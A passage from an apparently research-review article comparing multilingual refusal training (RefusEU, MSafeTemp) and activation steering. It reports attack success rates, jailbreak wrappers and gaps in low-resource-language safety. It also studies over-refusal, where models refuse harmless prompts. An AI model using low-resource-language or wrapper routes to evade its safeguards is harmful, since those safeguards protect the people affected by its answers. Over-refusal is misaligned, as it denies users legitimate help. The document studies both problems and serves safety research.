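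This is a reasonable measure of harm, because an English refusal gives a would-be fraudster no more help than a Slovak one. But it doesn't establish that the model has learned to refuse in Slovak. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows that an answer labelled "not harmful" isn't necessarily a genuine refusal. In one experiment, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters received English requests together with web pages in Chinese or Hindi, and had to answer in the language of the page. An automated audit of 200 answers without a harmful label classed only 40.0% as genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

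OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a released model rather than an experimental one, also switches to English for refusals. It answers nearly every RefusEU question with the same English sentence, and it replied in German to fewer than 1% of German prompts and in Spanish to 1.8% of Spanish ones. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scores between 71.4% and 78.7% in German on a professionally translated version of the MMLU questions, depending on how long it reasons, so its English refusals are a default behavior rather than a limit on what it can write.

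### How often the 8B model left the user's language

The next table gives the 8B model's language consistency in per cent.

| Prompt language | Before | Balanced | High-resource only | English only | No English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| German | 88.1 | 56.9 | 58.1 | 44.6 | 28.6 |
| Italian | 98.6 | 62.3 | 99.6 | 84.1 | 70.7 |
| French | 97.9 | 22.3 | 97.4 | 95.1 | 77.0 |
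| Spanish | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.4 |
| Portuguese | 100.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 83.2 |
| Polish | 91.1 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 75.9 | 82.9 |
| Czech | 82.1 | 82.4 | 90.4 | 40.8 | 80.9 |
| Slovak | 73.8 | 62.5 | 56.1 | 23.4 | 66.6 |
| Slovenian | 87.1 | 42.3 | 71.8 | 43.7 | 70.0 |
| Lithuanian | 90.0 | 89.4 | 67.1 | 57.7 | 48.7 |
| Latvian | 82.4 | 65.7 | 44.1 | 53.2 | 34.5 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues report a drop of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian after English-only training, but their per-language figures show drops of between 41 and 50 points. The 70B model hardly changed, staying at 98.9% or above in every language after every mix, except in Italian after balanced training (86.1%).

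Training on all 12 languages didn't solve the problem in the 8B model. Its average consistency fell from 90.9% to 68.5% after balanced training and to 68.2% after English-only training. (Several of the averages Krasnodębska and colleagues print don't match their table rows, so these are calculated from the rows.) English-only training mostly hurt the low-resource languages, while balanced training also hurt French, Italian and Portuguese. French consistency fell from 97.9% to 22.3%, even though the balanced mix included 2,889 French refusals.

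This counts against catastrophic forgetting as the main explanation, because a model shouldn't forget French while it trains on French. The switching doesn't require English training text either, since the model trained on the mix without English replied in German to only 28.6% of German prompts. It seems more likely that refusal training of almost any kind can make this model reply in another language, presumably English, although the published figures don't identify the language of the off-target replies.

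### Exam scores barely moved

Global-MMLU scores barely changed after training. Averaged over 11 languages (nine from RefusEU, plus Chinese and Korean), the 8B model scored 52.35% before training and between 52.04% and 52.36% afterwards. The 70B model went from 72.97% to between 72.73% and 72.88%. The largest drop in any single language was 0.74 points, for the 70B model in Lithuanian.

| 8B model | Global-MMLU | Replies in the prompt's language |
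|---|---|---|
| French, balanced training | 55.5% → 55.4% | 97.9% → 22.3% |
| German, English-only training | 53.4% → 53.8% | 88.1% → 44.6% |
| Czech, English-only training | 49.9% → 49.8% | 82.1% → 40.8% |

In German, the exam score rose slightly while the share of German replies halved. The exam only tests whether the model can read a German question and pick the right option, which it can still do. A team that relied on the exam alone would report that the training had no side effects in German.

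However, the two columns come from different kinds of prompt. Krasnodębska and colleagues measured consistency on the harmful test questions, where most replies after training are refusals. The consistency figures therefore can't rule out that the model learned to refuse in English while still answering ordinary German questions in German, which would be a much smaller problem for most users.

### Fluency, correctness and harmless requests

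The team did run one test on harmless writing. They gave the models 50 prompts per language, which asked for a rephrased sentence, an opinion or a polite request. A larger OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the replies from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness, meaning how well they did what the prompt asked. Each cell gives the average for the high-resource languages, then for the low-resource ones.

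| Training data | 8B fluency | 8B correctness | 70B fluency | 70B correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (abliterated) | 4.31 / 2.05 | 3.76 / 2.05 | 4.36 / 4.01 | 4.53 / 4.15 |
| Balanced | 4.31 / 2.48 | 3.64 / 1.71 | 4.90 / 4.11 | 4.32 / 3.31 |
| High-resource only | 4.19 / 2.46 | 3.32 / 1.59 | 4.74 / 4.68 | 3.95 / 3.55 |
| English only | 4.28 / 2.46 | 3.95 / 1.14 | 4.65 / 4.46 | 4.72 / 3.48 |
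| No English | 3.52 / 1.09 | 3.52 / 1.63 | 4.91 / 3.49 | 4.17 / 3.71 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the 70B model wrote more fluently after training in most cases but followed prompts less well, especially in low-resource languages. The 8B model was already poor in those languages, and its correctness score in them fell almost to the minimum after English-only training. Its fluency clearly dropped only when the training left out English.

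Some of these figures are probably wrong. For the 8B model trained without English, the fluency and correctness scores are identical in each of the six high-resource languages, which is very unlikely by chance. The same is true of the untrained 8B model in each of the six low-resource languages. The drop in fluency after training without English may therefore come from a copying error. Many scores, such as 4.93, also can't be the average of 50 whole numbers, though they could be the average of 30. The drop in the 70B model's correctness in low-resource languages is the most reliable finding, since it appears after training on each of the four mixes and is fairly large.

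These prompts are also the only evidence on over-refusal, because the paper and its appendices include no test for it. Every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal and the data contain no harmless questions, so training could teach a model to refuse harmless requests too. A model that refused everything would score close to 1 for correctness on the 50 harmless prompts, and neither model scored that low in the high-resource languages. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model scored 1.14 after English-only training, which could reflect widespread refusal of harmless requests, but English replies or nonsense could produce the same score.

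### One training language at a time

The results of the single-language runs depend heavily on the training language. The figures below are percentages for the 8B model. "Harmful" is the attack success rate and "consistent" is language consistency. The first two columns of figures are averages over all 12 test languages.

| Trained in | Harmful | Consistent | Consistent in the training language | Harmful in Slovak | Consistent in Slovak |
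|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5 | 68.2 | 100.0 | 3.6 | 23.4 |
| German | 5.8 | 43.8 | 17.0 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| Italian | 10.8 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 25.3 | 78.6 |
| French | 3.5 | 49.5 | 95.6 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Spanish | 8.3 | 63.4 | 98.8 | 8.4 | 31.2 |
| Portuguese | 11.5 | 84.7 | 99.6 | 23.7 | 70.7 |
| Polish | 8.1 | 61.8 | 76.9 | 8.5 | 27.1 |
| Czech | 8.3 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 6.1 | 24.8 |
| Slovak | 11.2 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 5.0 | 48.1 |
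| Slovenian | 10.8 | 63.4 | 74.6 | 9.1 | 45.7 |
| Lithuanian | 15.1 | 43.7 | 57.1 | 12.3 | 5.1 |
| Latvian | 20.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 18.4 | 16.0 |

Training refusals in English reduced harmful answers the most, and training in Latvian the least. After Latvian training, the model still answered 35.0% of English prompts harmfully, compared with 8.1% of Latvian ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that safety transfers well between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, but this does not hold for every pair. Training in French made the model safer on Slovak prompts than training in Czech or even Slovak did.

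The strangest result came from training on German refusals alone. The model then replied in German to only 17.0% of German prompts, down from 88.1%. The preferred and rejected answers were both in German, so nothing in the data favoured another language.

DPO has a known weakness that could produce this. It rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and the gap can widen while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. In practice, DPO tends to push both probabilities towards zero, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes. A theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the lost probability can shift to outputs that appear in neither answer, particularly ones that were already likely. For a model built mainly for English, an English refusal could easily be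 such an output.

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The problem was worst for preference pairs whose two answers had similar representations in the model. RefusEU's German pairs may be similar in this way, because more than 40% of the "harmful" German answers in the audit weren't dangerous, and 28% didn't answer the question.

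Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit all the results. The French pairs were nearly as weak in the audit, yet after French training 95.6% of replies to French prompts were in French. German consistency also fell in all 12 single-language runs, to as little as 11.9% after Lithuanian training. The cause may therefore be how this model handles the German test questions, regardless of the training language. Even before training, both abliterated models gave fewer harmful answers in German than in any other language.

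### Does keeping the user's language make a small model less safe?

Krasnodębska and colleagues compared runs in which language consistency happened to be higher or lower, and concluded that explicitly enforcing consistency can reduce safety in smaller models. They did not enforce consistency in any of their experiments, for example by instructing the model to reply in Slovak.

Some of those comparisons suggest a trade-off between keeping replies in Slovak and preventing harmful ones. Italian and Portuguese training kept most Slovak replies in Slovak but left about a quarter of them harmful, whereas French training left fewer in Slovak and fewer harmful. Across the 12 single-language runs, the rank correlation between language consistency and attack success in Slovak is 0.47. It rises to 0.85 without the Lithuanian and Latvian runs, which had low consistency and high attack success.

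A rough calculation also suggests that switching to English makes the 8B model look safer than it is. After English-only training, 3.63% of its replies to Slovak prompts were harmful and 23.4% were in Slovak. If all the harmful replies were in Slovak, about 15.5% of its Slovak replies were harmful. That would be close to the 70B model's 13.5%, and the 70B model almost always replied in Slovak. The 8B model's true rate could be lower, because some of its harmful replies may have been in English.

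But a model can improve on both measures at once. The 8B model replied in Czech twice as often after training on the mix without English as after English-only training (80.9% against 40.8%), and it gave fewer harmful answers in Czech (1.7% against 2.4%). Both measures also improved in Slovenian, and in Slovak consistency nearly tripled with no loss of safety. The mix may have done better because it had eleven times as much data. The single-language pattern may have arisen because Italian and Portuguese pairs changed the model less, which would leave both its rate of harmful answers and its language consistency closer to where they started. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a small model can't both refuse harmful requests and reply consistently in Slovak.

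A direct test would train for reply language as well as refusal, for instance with a Slovak refusal as the preferred answer and an English refusal as the rejected one. Researchers outside safety have used preference training to control reply language, with mixed effects on ability. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), a method related to DPO kept two families of small models to one language without a significant loss on Korean multiple-choice questions. In *TLPO* (2026), which treated any English in a reply as an error, DPO raised the share of acceptable replies from 63.3% to 72.7%, but every training method tested lowered accuracy on general tasks. The stricter rule may explain the difference, since it also penalises English technical terms in an otherwise good answer.

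Krasnodębska and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem by having the small model work in English. A separate translation model, EuroLLM-9B, translated each of the 50 harmless prompts into English and the reply back into the original language. In the low-resource languages, this made the 8B models' replies more fluent and correct, including those of the ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model, but the 70B models gained little.

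## Training with paired harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp, a dataset that is much larger than RefusEU and also contains harmless prompts. Many of its harmful prompts have a harmless twin with almost the same wording, meant to keep a model from refusing too much as it becomes safer. Whether the twins work depends partly on how often models already refuse harmless prompts, which varies by model, by language and by how researchers choose the prompts.

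### How often released models refuse harmless prompts

The choice of prompts can change a model's measured refusal rate tenfold. For MORBench, the seven-language benchmark from *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, a language model wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote them as harmless ones that sound dangerous. The researchers used the activations of several target models to select the rewritten prompts most likely to be refused. Llama 2 7B refused 6.0% of the English prompts in the unselected pool and 61.3% of the selected ones.

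The same model refused 16% of the selected prompts in Japanese, 8% in French, 6% in Chinese and 1% in Italian. The paper attributes such differences to uneven safety tuning, but the prompts are not translations of each other, so the Italian ones may be milder. Two Llama 2 models complied with 6% and 8% of the harmful Italian prompts, compared with 4% of the English ones, so they could still refuse in Italian.

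Akinode and colleagues avoided this problem by having people translate the same 100 harmless prompts into African languages. One prompt asks for a guide to getting an edge in online exams. The table shows percentages for English and for the average of six African languages.

| Model | Answered, English → African | Refused | Off target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 → 32 | 45 → 41 | 13 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 → 24 | 72 → 59 | 12 → 17 |
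| Grok 4.3 | 41 → 41 | 52 → 44 | 7 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 → 38 | 41 → 24 | 12 → 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 → 30 | 46 → 42 | 16 → 28 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 41 → 28 | 48 → 39 | 11 → 32 |

All eight models in the test, including the two not shown, refused fewer harmless prompts in the African languages on average. Only GPT-5.2 clearly answered more of them. The other models mostly replaced refusals with off-target replies, so their lower refusal rates didn't make them more useful.

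The refusal rates in this table are probably too high. GPT-4.1 labelled the replies, and its instructions, as printed in the paper, describe every request as harmful and include no label for a helpful answer to a harmless request. On harmful prompts, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 79.8% of the time in Swahili but only 57.0% in Amharic, so small differences between languages mean little.

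Neuwinger and colleagues gave eight open models harmless counterparts to the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, in 60 languages. On average, Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of these harmless prompts, about a ninth of GPT-OSS-20B's rate. The next table shows refusal rates (%) in six of the languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Dutch | Yoruba | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
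| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 20.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 33.0 | 41.0 | 31.3 | 25.2 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 11.7 | 13.1 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.1 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 27.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

A low refusal rate on harmless prompts can be a sign of weak safety. Apertus v1.5, a Swiss model, refused 33.0% of harmless prompts in English and 3.1% in Yoruba, but it answered 0.3% of harmful prompts in English and 15.5% in Yoruba. It seems to refuse less in Yoruba whether or not the prompt is harmful.

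Llama 3.3 shows the same trade-off between other languages. In Dutch it answered only 0.4% of harmful prompts but refused 27.8% of harmless ones. In Japanese it answered 14.5% of harmful prompts and refused 0.7% of harmless ones. The model may distinguish the two kinds of prompt about equally well in both languages but refuse more readily in Dutch. Training that only makes it refuse more in Japanese could therefore cause the over-refusal already seen in Dutch.

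These comparisons are also approximate because the twins contain different words in each language, and many more of them passed quality checks in some languages than in others.

### How one template produces three kinds of prompt

Multilingual safety data is hard to produce automatically because a well-aligned model often refuses to translate harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the harmful words before translation. They take 2,500 harmful English prompts from the existing WildGuardMix dataset and process each one as follows.

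1. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, replaces the words that carry the harm with labelled slots. A request to encourage students to join in bullying a classmate becomes "Write a message encouraging [group] to join in the [activity] of a [person]." A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template makes sense and still fits the original request.
2. Gemma translates the text around the slots and writes two paraphrases, which gives three templates per language. The second model checks the translation, and Gemma corrects only the parts it flags.
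3. Gemma fills the slots with harmful words in the target language. It writes up to five versions of each template, or 15 per original prompt and language.
4. For a localized version, it draws on a list of groups, events and institutions from the culture concerned. A judge rejects any that don't fit the sentence, and only 28% of the templates get a localized version.
5. For a harmless twin, Gemma fills the same slots with harmless words. The bullying template could become a request to encourage students to join in the birthday celebration of a classmate.

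The localized prompts exist because translated prompts usually keep their English references. In one German example, Olmo 3 7B refused all five ordinary versions of the bullying template, including one about football fans harassing a referee, but complied when the prompt named a real far-right movement and asked it to harass naturalized citizens. After training on MSafeTemp, it refused that prompt too. Overall, however, localized prompts lowered attack success for most of the released models and raised it for a few.

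A judge further divides the harmless candidates into prompts that can be answered in full and prompts that have a legitimate purpose but call for an answer that leaves out dangerous details. The training data includes both kinds, but only the first counts towards the over-refusal rate, because refusing the second isn't clearly a mistake.

Harmful prompts far outnumber harmless ones. The WildGuardMix part of the dataset has about 1.8 million prompts, of which roughly 207,000 are harmless, or about one for every eight harmful prompts. The versions Gemma wrote to be harmless often remained unsafe or lost their meaning, and the judge accepted only 52% of them.

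### What a model can learn from twins

If every training prompt that begins "Write a message encouraging" is harmful and is answered with a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing any prompt that begins that way, without learning to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It would then refuse a harmless request with the same opening, such as one for a birthday message.

When a harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one that has the same opening, the opening no longer predicts whether the model should refuse or help. The model has to use the words that differ, such as "bullying" and "birthday celebration". The templates are translated, so the same reasoning applies in each training language.

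Neuwinger and colleagues' own data contained a shortcut of this kind. Most WildGuardMix prompts are long, elaborate attempts to trick a model, so almost all the short task requests in the safety data were answered with refusals. The team added short harmless requests, such as "Explain..." and "Write...", with ordinary answers to stop the model from learning that short requests are dangerous.

Twins could encourage a different shortcut, though. If the harmful prompt contains an alarming word and its harmless twin doesn't, a model can fit both by refusing whenever the word appears, even in a question about how to prevent bullying. To discourage this, some training prompts need to use alarming words for harmless purposes. Some of the added short requests do, because Gemma kept sensitive wording where it sounded natural.

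Training on harmless prompts also doesn't always reduce overrefusal by much. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* describes using DPO to train models on 2,400 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with GPT-4o's answer preferred over the model's own. On MORBench, the refusal rate fell only from 32.6% to 31.8% for Llama 2 and from 25.4% to 23.9% for Qwen2.5.

### Fewer harmful answers, with mixed effects on over-refusal

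Neuwinger and colleagues trained four chat models in two stages. In the SFT stage, they trained each model for one epoch on a mixture of refusals, answers to harmless prompts and general instruction data. Llama and Olmo were trained on a sample of 400,000 examples, and the two Apertus models on the full mixture.

In the DPO stage, each model generated its own candidate replies. For harmful prompts, the preferred reply was a refusal and the rejected reply was an unsafe answer. For harmless prompts, a system instruction also made the model refuse, and this refusal presumably served as a rejected reply.

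Each cell in the next table gives the rate, in per cent, before training, after SFT and after DPO. The HarmBench columns are averages over 60 languages. The WildGuard column is an average over 44 languages and uses 500 original prompts that the team kept out of training.

| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless refused, HarmBench | Harmless refused, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 12.5 → 14.2 → 8.0 |
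| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 29.6 → 13.8 → 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 3.1 → 20.2 → 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 7.4 → 6.8 → 2.6 |

All four models ended up safer. Over-refusal fell in both Apertus models, changed little in Llama and rose sharply in Olmo, which had rarely refused harmless prompts before.

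Over-refusal on HarmBench rose during SFT in three of the four models despite the paired harmless prompts, and DPO then reduced it. A likely reason is that SFT only trains the model on good answers to harmless prompts, whereas DPO can also penalize it for refusing them. Many of the refusals after SFT were partial or hedged. Counting only full refusals in a sample of replies from Apertus and Llama removed most of the increase.

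It isn't clear how much the twin prompts contributed. The main results don't include a run on the same data without them, so the improvement after DPO could come mostly from DPO itself.

Tests with jailbreak wrappers suggest that the models still respond partly to phrasing. A wrapper is text added around a request, such as role-play instructions, to get past a model's safety training. The four models answered between 22% and 32% of wrapped harmful requests before training and at most 1.0% afterwards. But the refusal rate for harmless requests in the same wrappers also rose, from 10.0% to 21.3% in Olmo and by two to three percentage points in the other three models. Few ordinary users write prompts like this, so the extra refusals probably matter little in practice outside Olmo.

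### The cost in knowledge and mathematics

The same training lowered most scores on MMLU, the exam questions, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in English.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 → 60.1 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 70.2 → 63.1 → 64.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.1 → 60.6 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 → 65.2 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

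Neuwinger and colleagues describe the loss as modest on MMLU and larger on GSM8K. This description understates the loss for Llama, which dropped 8.4 points on MMLU and 15.5 on GSM8K. RefusEU training barely changed exam scores, but it used only DPO and far fewer examples.

Something other than learning to refuse may have caused these losses. The base version of Apertus 8B, before its developers trained it to follow instructions, scored 49.9% on GSM8K. The finished chat model scored 63.3%, and SFT on the new mixture lowered this to 50.3%. The new training may have overwritten some of the maths skills the developers had taught the model. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general instruction data and the strength of the SFT stage contributed. Training on the general data alone would show how much of the loss comes from the safety examples.

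The results table has no measure of fluency or language consistency, and no test of knowledge in other languages. Language switching like that of the 8B RefusEU model would therefore have gone unnoticed.

### Languages outside the training data

Sixteen of the 60 HarmBench languages, including Basque, Georgian, Hausa, Urdu and Zulu, were absent from the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues report that safety improved almost as much in these languages as in the 44 training languages. Safety training therefore doesn't seem to require examples in every language it is meant to cover.

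Some of the held-out languages are easier tests than others. Bosnian is very close to Croatian and Serbian, which were both in the training data, and Galician is close to Portuguese. Basque and Georgian have no close relative in the training data, so improvements in those two are stronger evidence that safety transfers widely.

Attack success fell by fewer points in English, where it was already lower. In Apertus 8B, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 5.5% to 0.9% in English and from 10.3% to 1.4% on average across all 60 languages, which narrowed the gap from 4.8 percentage points to 0.5.

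On localized prompts, attack success fell from 11.4% to 0.1% in Apertus 8B and from 13.1% to 0.9% in Llama, averaged over 58 languages. The comparison has no figures for Olmo after training. It also has none for localized prompts in English or Zulu, because the team made no list of local references for those two languages.

### Some "harmless" prompts may be harmful

Safety experts checked a sample of the prompts. In 300 checks of prompts labeled harmless, they judged the label wrong 57 times, were unsure 37 times and skipped the question 10 times. They often thought that a softened or fictional request was still harmful.

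Such errors would make over-refusal look worse than it is, because correctly refusing a mislabelled prompt counts as over-refusal. If 19% of the prompts labelled harmless are really harmful, as the 57 judgments suggest, a model that refused exactly those prompts would have a measured over-refusal rate of 19% despite making no mistakes. If GPT-OSS-20B refused all of them, its measured rate of 31.8% would mean that it refused only about 16% of the prompts that really are harmless.

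The size of this bias probably differs between languages. The English and German raters endorsed 158 of 160 labels, counting harmful and harmless prompts together. The Croatian rater endorsed 24 of 40 and the Greek rater 22 of 40. With only one or two raters per language, the gap could reflect strict raters as much as bad prompts. A higher measured rate in Croatian than in English isn't good evidence that the model is more cautious in Croatian.

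Mislabelled prompts also affect comparisons before and after training. Some of the increase in Olmo's refusal rate, from 2.7% to 19.8%, may be correct refusals of prompts that it used to answer. Apertus v1.5's rate fell from 23.2% to 6.0%. If 19% of the prompts are harmful, the trained model must answer most of the harmful ones, so part of its apparent improvement would be a loss of safety.

### The test resembles the training data

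The same pipeline produced the training and test prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues kept the original prompts for the two sets separate, so no test prompt is a reworded training prompt. But Gemma wrote the harmless versions for both sets, in the same style and with the same kinds of slots, and related models judged them. A trained model could therefore learn to recognize this pipeline's harmless prompts without getting better at recognizing harmless requests from real users.

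This would make over-refusal after training look lower than it is. It wouldn't affect the score before training, so the improvement would look too large. Mislabelled prompts can push the score the other way, and the data don't show how far the two errors cancel out.

OR-Bench, an English over-refusal test that the pipeline didn't produce, gives a partial check. Its rates before training, after SFT and after DPO were:

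| Model | OR-Bench prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 83.2 → 45.6 → 38.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 |

According to the team's judge model, about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts are harmful, so a perfect model would refuse about 20% rather than none. Before training, Apertus 8B must have refused at least about 78% of the harmless prompts, even if it refused all the harmful ones. After training, it refused at most 43% of the harmless prompts. Over-refusal therefore fell in this model, and a similar calculation shows that it also fell in Apertus v1.5.

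Llama's results are harder to interpret. Before training, it refused at most 6% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. Afterwards it refused between 6% and 31%, depending on how many of its refusals were of harmful prompts. Its over-refusal on OR-Bench probably didn't fall and may have risen a lot, whereas on the WildGuard twins it fell from 7.4% to 2.6%. This could happen if Llama had learned to react to alarming words, because OR-Bench prompts sound dangerous and most of the twins don't.

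OR-Bench covers only English, so the results on over-refusal in other languages depend on the pipeline's own harmless versions of harmful prompts. The human-translated harmless prompts from Akinode and colleagues would be a useful independent test, provided the judge's instructions were rewritten for harmless requests. They cover three languages that were in the training data (Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba) and three that were not (Hausa, Igbo and Chichewa).

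## Steering refusal in six low-resource languages while the model runs

Training changes the weights, so its side effects can appear in any conversation, whereas an operator can switch steering off for prompts that don't need it. Steering could also work with little data in the target language if a refusal direction computed from English prompts has the same effect on prompts in Khmer or Yoruba.

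### Does one refusal direction serve every language?

Wang and colleagues tested refusal steering in 14 languages on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They computed refusal directions from English, German and Thai prompts and added each one while the models answered harmful prompts. Compliance fell to almost zero in most languages, whichever direction they used. The exception was Yoruba, where the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance from 58% to 28%, compared with 0% in most other languages.

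Yoruba was also the only one of the 14 languages in which the models complied with most harmful prompts before steering. The evidence for transfer is therefore strongest in languages where the models complied less often and needed steering least.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The drops in Bashkir and Tajik are large, but the remaining compliance rates are still too high for the model to be safe in those languages.

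Transfer also depended on which language the direction was computed from. Directions from English or Belarusian prompts influenced refusal in most of the languages tested, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had little reliable effect, even in the language they came from. This is probably because Qwen barely separates harmful from harmless prompts in Bashkir or Tajik, which leaves little difference to compute a direction from. Ivanova measured this separation with a standard score of how distinct two clusters are, which has a maximum of 1, and found 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir.

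That measure doesn't predict safety in every model, though. In Llama, Wang and colleagues found better separation in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although Llama complies with far more harmful requests in Yoruba. Poor translations may also have affected the newer results, since they would blur the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, not of the three languages themselves.

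The two studies suggest computing the refusal direction in a language where the model already refuses reliably, and expecting only a partial effect in languages the model handles poorly. They provide little evidence about side effects, because their results for adding the direction cover only harmful prompts.

### What happens when steering is always on

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) describes a method that raises a prompt's activations along the English refusal direction to a minimum level if they fall below it. Faruna applied the method to about 100 harmful and 50 harmless prompts in each of six languages: Yoruba, Igbo, Igala, Hausa, Swahili and Arabic.

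Llama-3-8B then refused between 96% and 100% of the harmless prompts in every language. How often Qwen2.5-7B refused harmless prompts varied by language. At the highest steering strength, it refused about half of the harmful prompts in both Igala (51%) and Hausa (55%), but 6% of the harmless ones in Igala and 50% in Hausa.

In the 128 replies Faruna read, the 7B and 8B models mostly wrote that they were unsure of the language, so many of these refusals were unrelated to harm. Such a reply keeps a harmful request from succeeding, but a user with a harmless question would get it too. A variant that steers with a narrower component of the activations may do less damage, but this is unknown because Faruna reports the variant's refusal rate on harmless requests as zero in one place and as unmeasured in another.

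In Arabic, steering mostly made the models less safe. Qwen's refusal rate for harmful Arabic prompts fell from 11% to 1%. But Wang and colleagues had found that adding the English direction reduced harmful compliance across the languages they tested, including Arabic. The results may differ because Faruna steered Qwen at layer 26, much later than the middle layers where other researchers found the direction most effective.

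One remedy is to steer only when a prompt looks harmful. This requires recognising harmful prompts in languages where the model often fails to refuse them.

### Harmful prompts still score as harmful, but lower

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered it and answered anyway. To separate these cases, Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from their ten high-resource languages and scored every prompt against it. The score is a projection:

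s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the list of activations at the last token of prompt x in one layer, and v is the direction, scaled to length one. The dot means multiplying each number in h(x) by the matching number in v and adding the products. A high score means the prompt is towards the harmful side.

In most of the 23 languages, including some where the model rarely refuses, a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. That chance would be about 50% if the model did not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. But harmful prompts score lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer of them reach the range in which the model refuses. When the team added increasing amounts of the direction to Qwen's activations, refusals peaked at a larger amount in low-resource languages.

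Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, were more pessimistic about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts was less than 10% of the English gap in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%.

Even a small gap between average scores can be enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts average 10 in English and 1 in Twi, while harmless prompts average 0 in both. The gap in Twi is only 10% of the English one, but if Twi scores stay within 0.3 of their averages, every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one. A threshold of 5, halfway between the English averages, would classify all the Twi prompts as harmless, but a threshold of 0.5 would classify them all correctly.

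This doesn't fully reconcile the two studies. In half of the combinations Oppong and colleagues tested, translated harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, so no threshold would sort them well. They used different prompts, which native speakers had corrected, and a direction from English alone. They also reported these results at layer 16 for every model, whereas Aziz and colleagues chose a layer for each model. For Qwen the two layers are almost the same (16 and 15), so the choice of layer isn't the whole explanation. The optimistic result may depend partly on the prompts.

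### How the classifier decides when to steer

The steering method that Aziz and colleagues built on these scores works as follows.

1. Compute a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, from 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts per language.
2. Turn the ten directions into ten perpendicular axes. A prompt's position along these axes gives ten numbers, which carry more information than a single score.
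3. Fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights the ten numbers and adds them up to a score g.
4. Add 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language to the training data, and choose the threshold τ that best separates the harmful from the harmless examples.
5. For a new prompt, compute g once. If g is above τ, add λv to the activations at one layer while the model writes its reply. If it isn't, weaken the direction instead, to prevent needless refusals.

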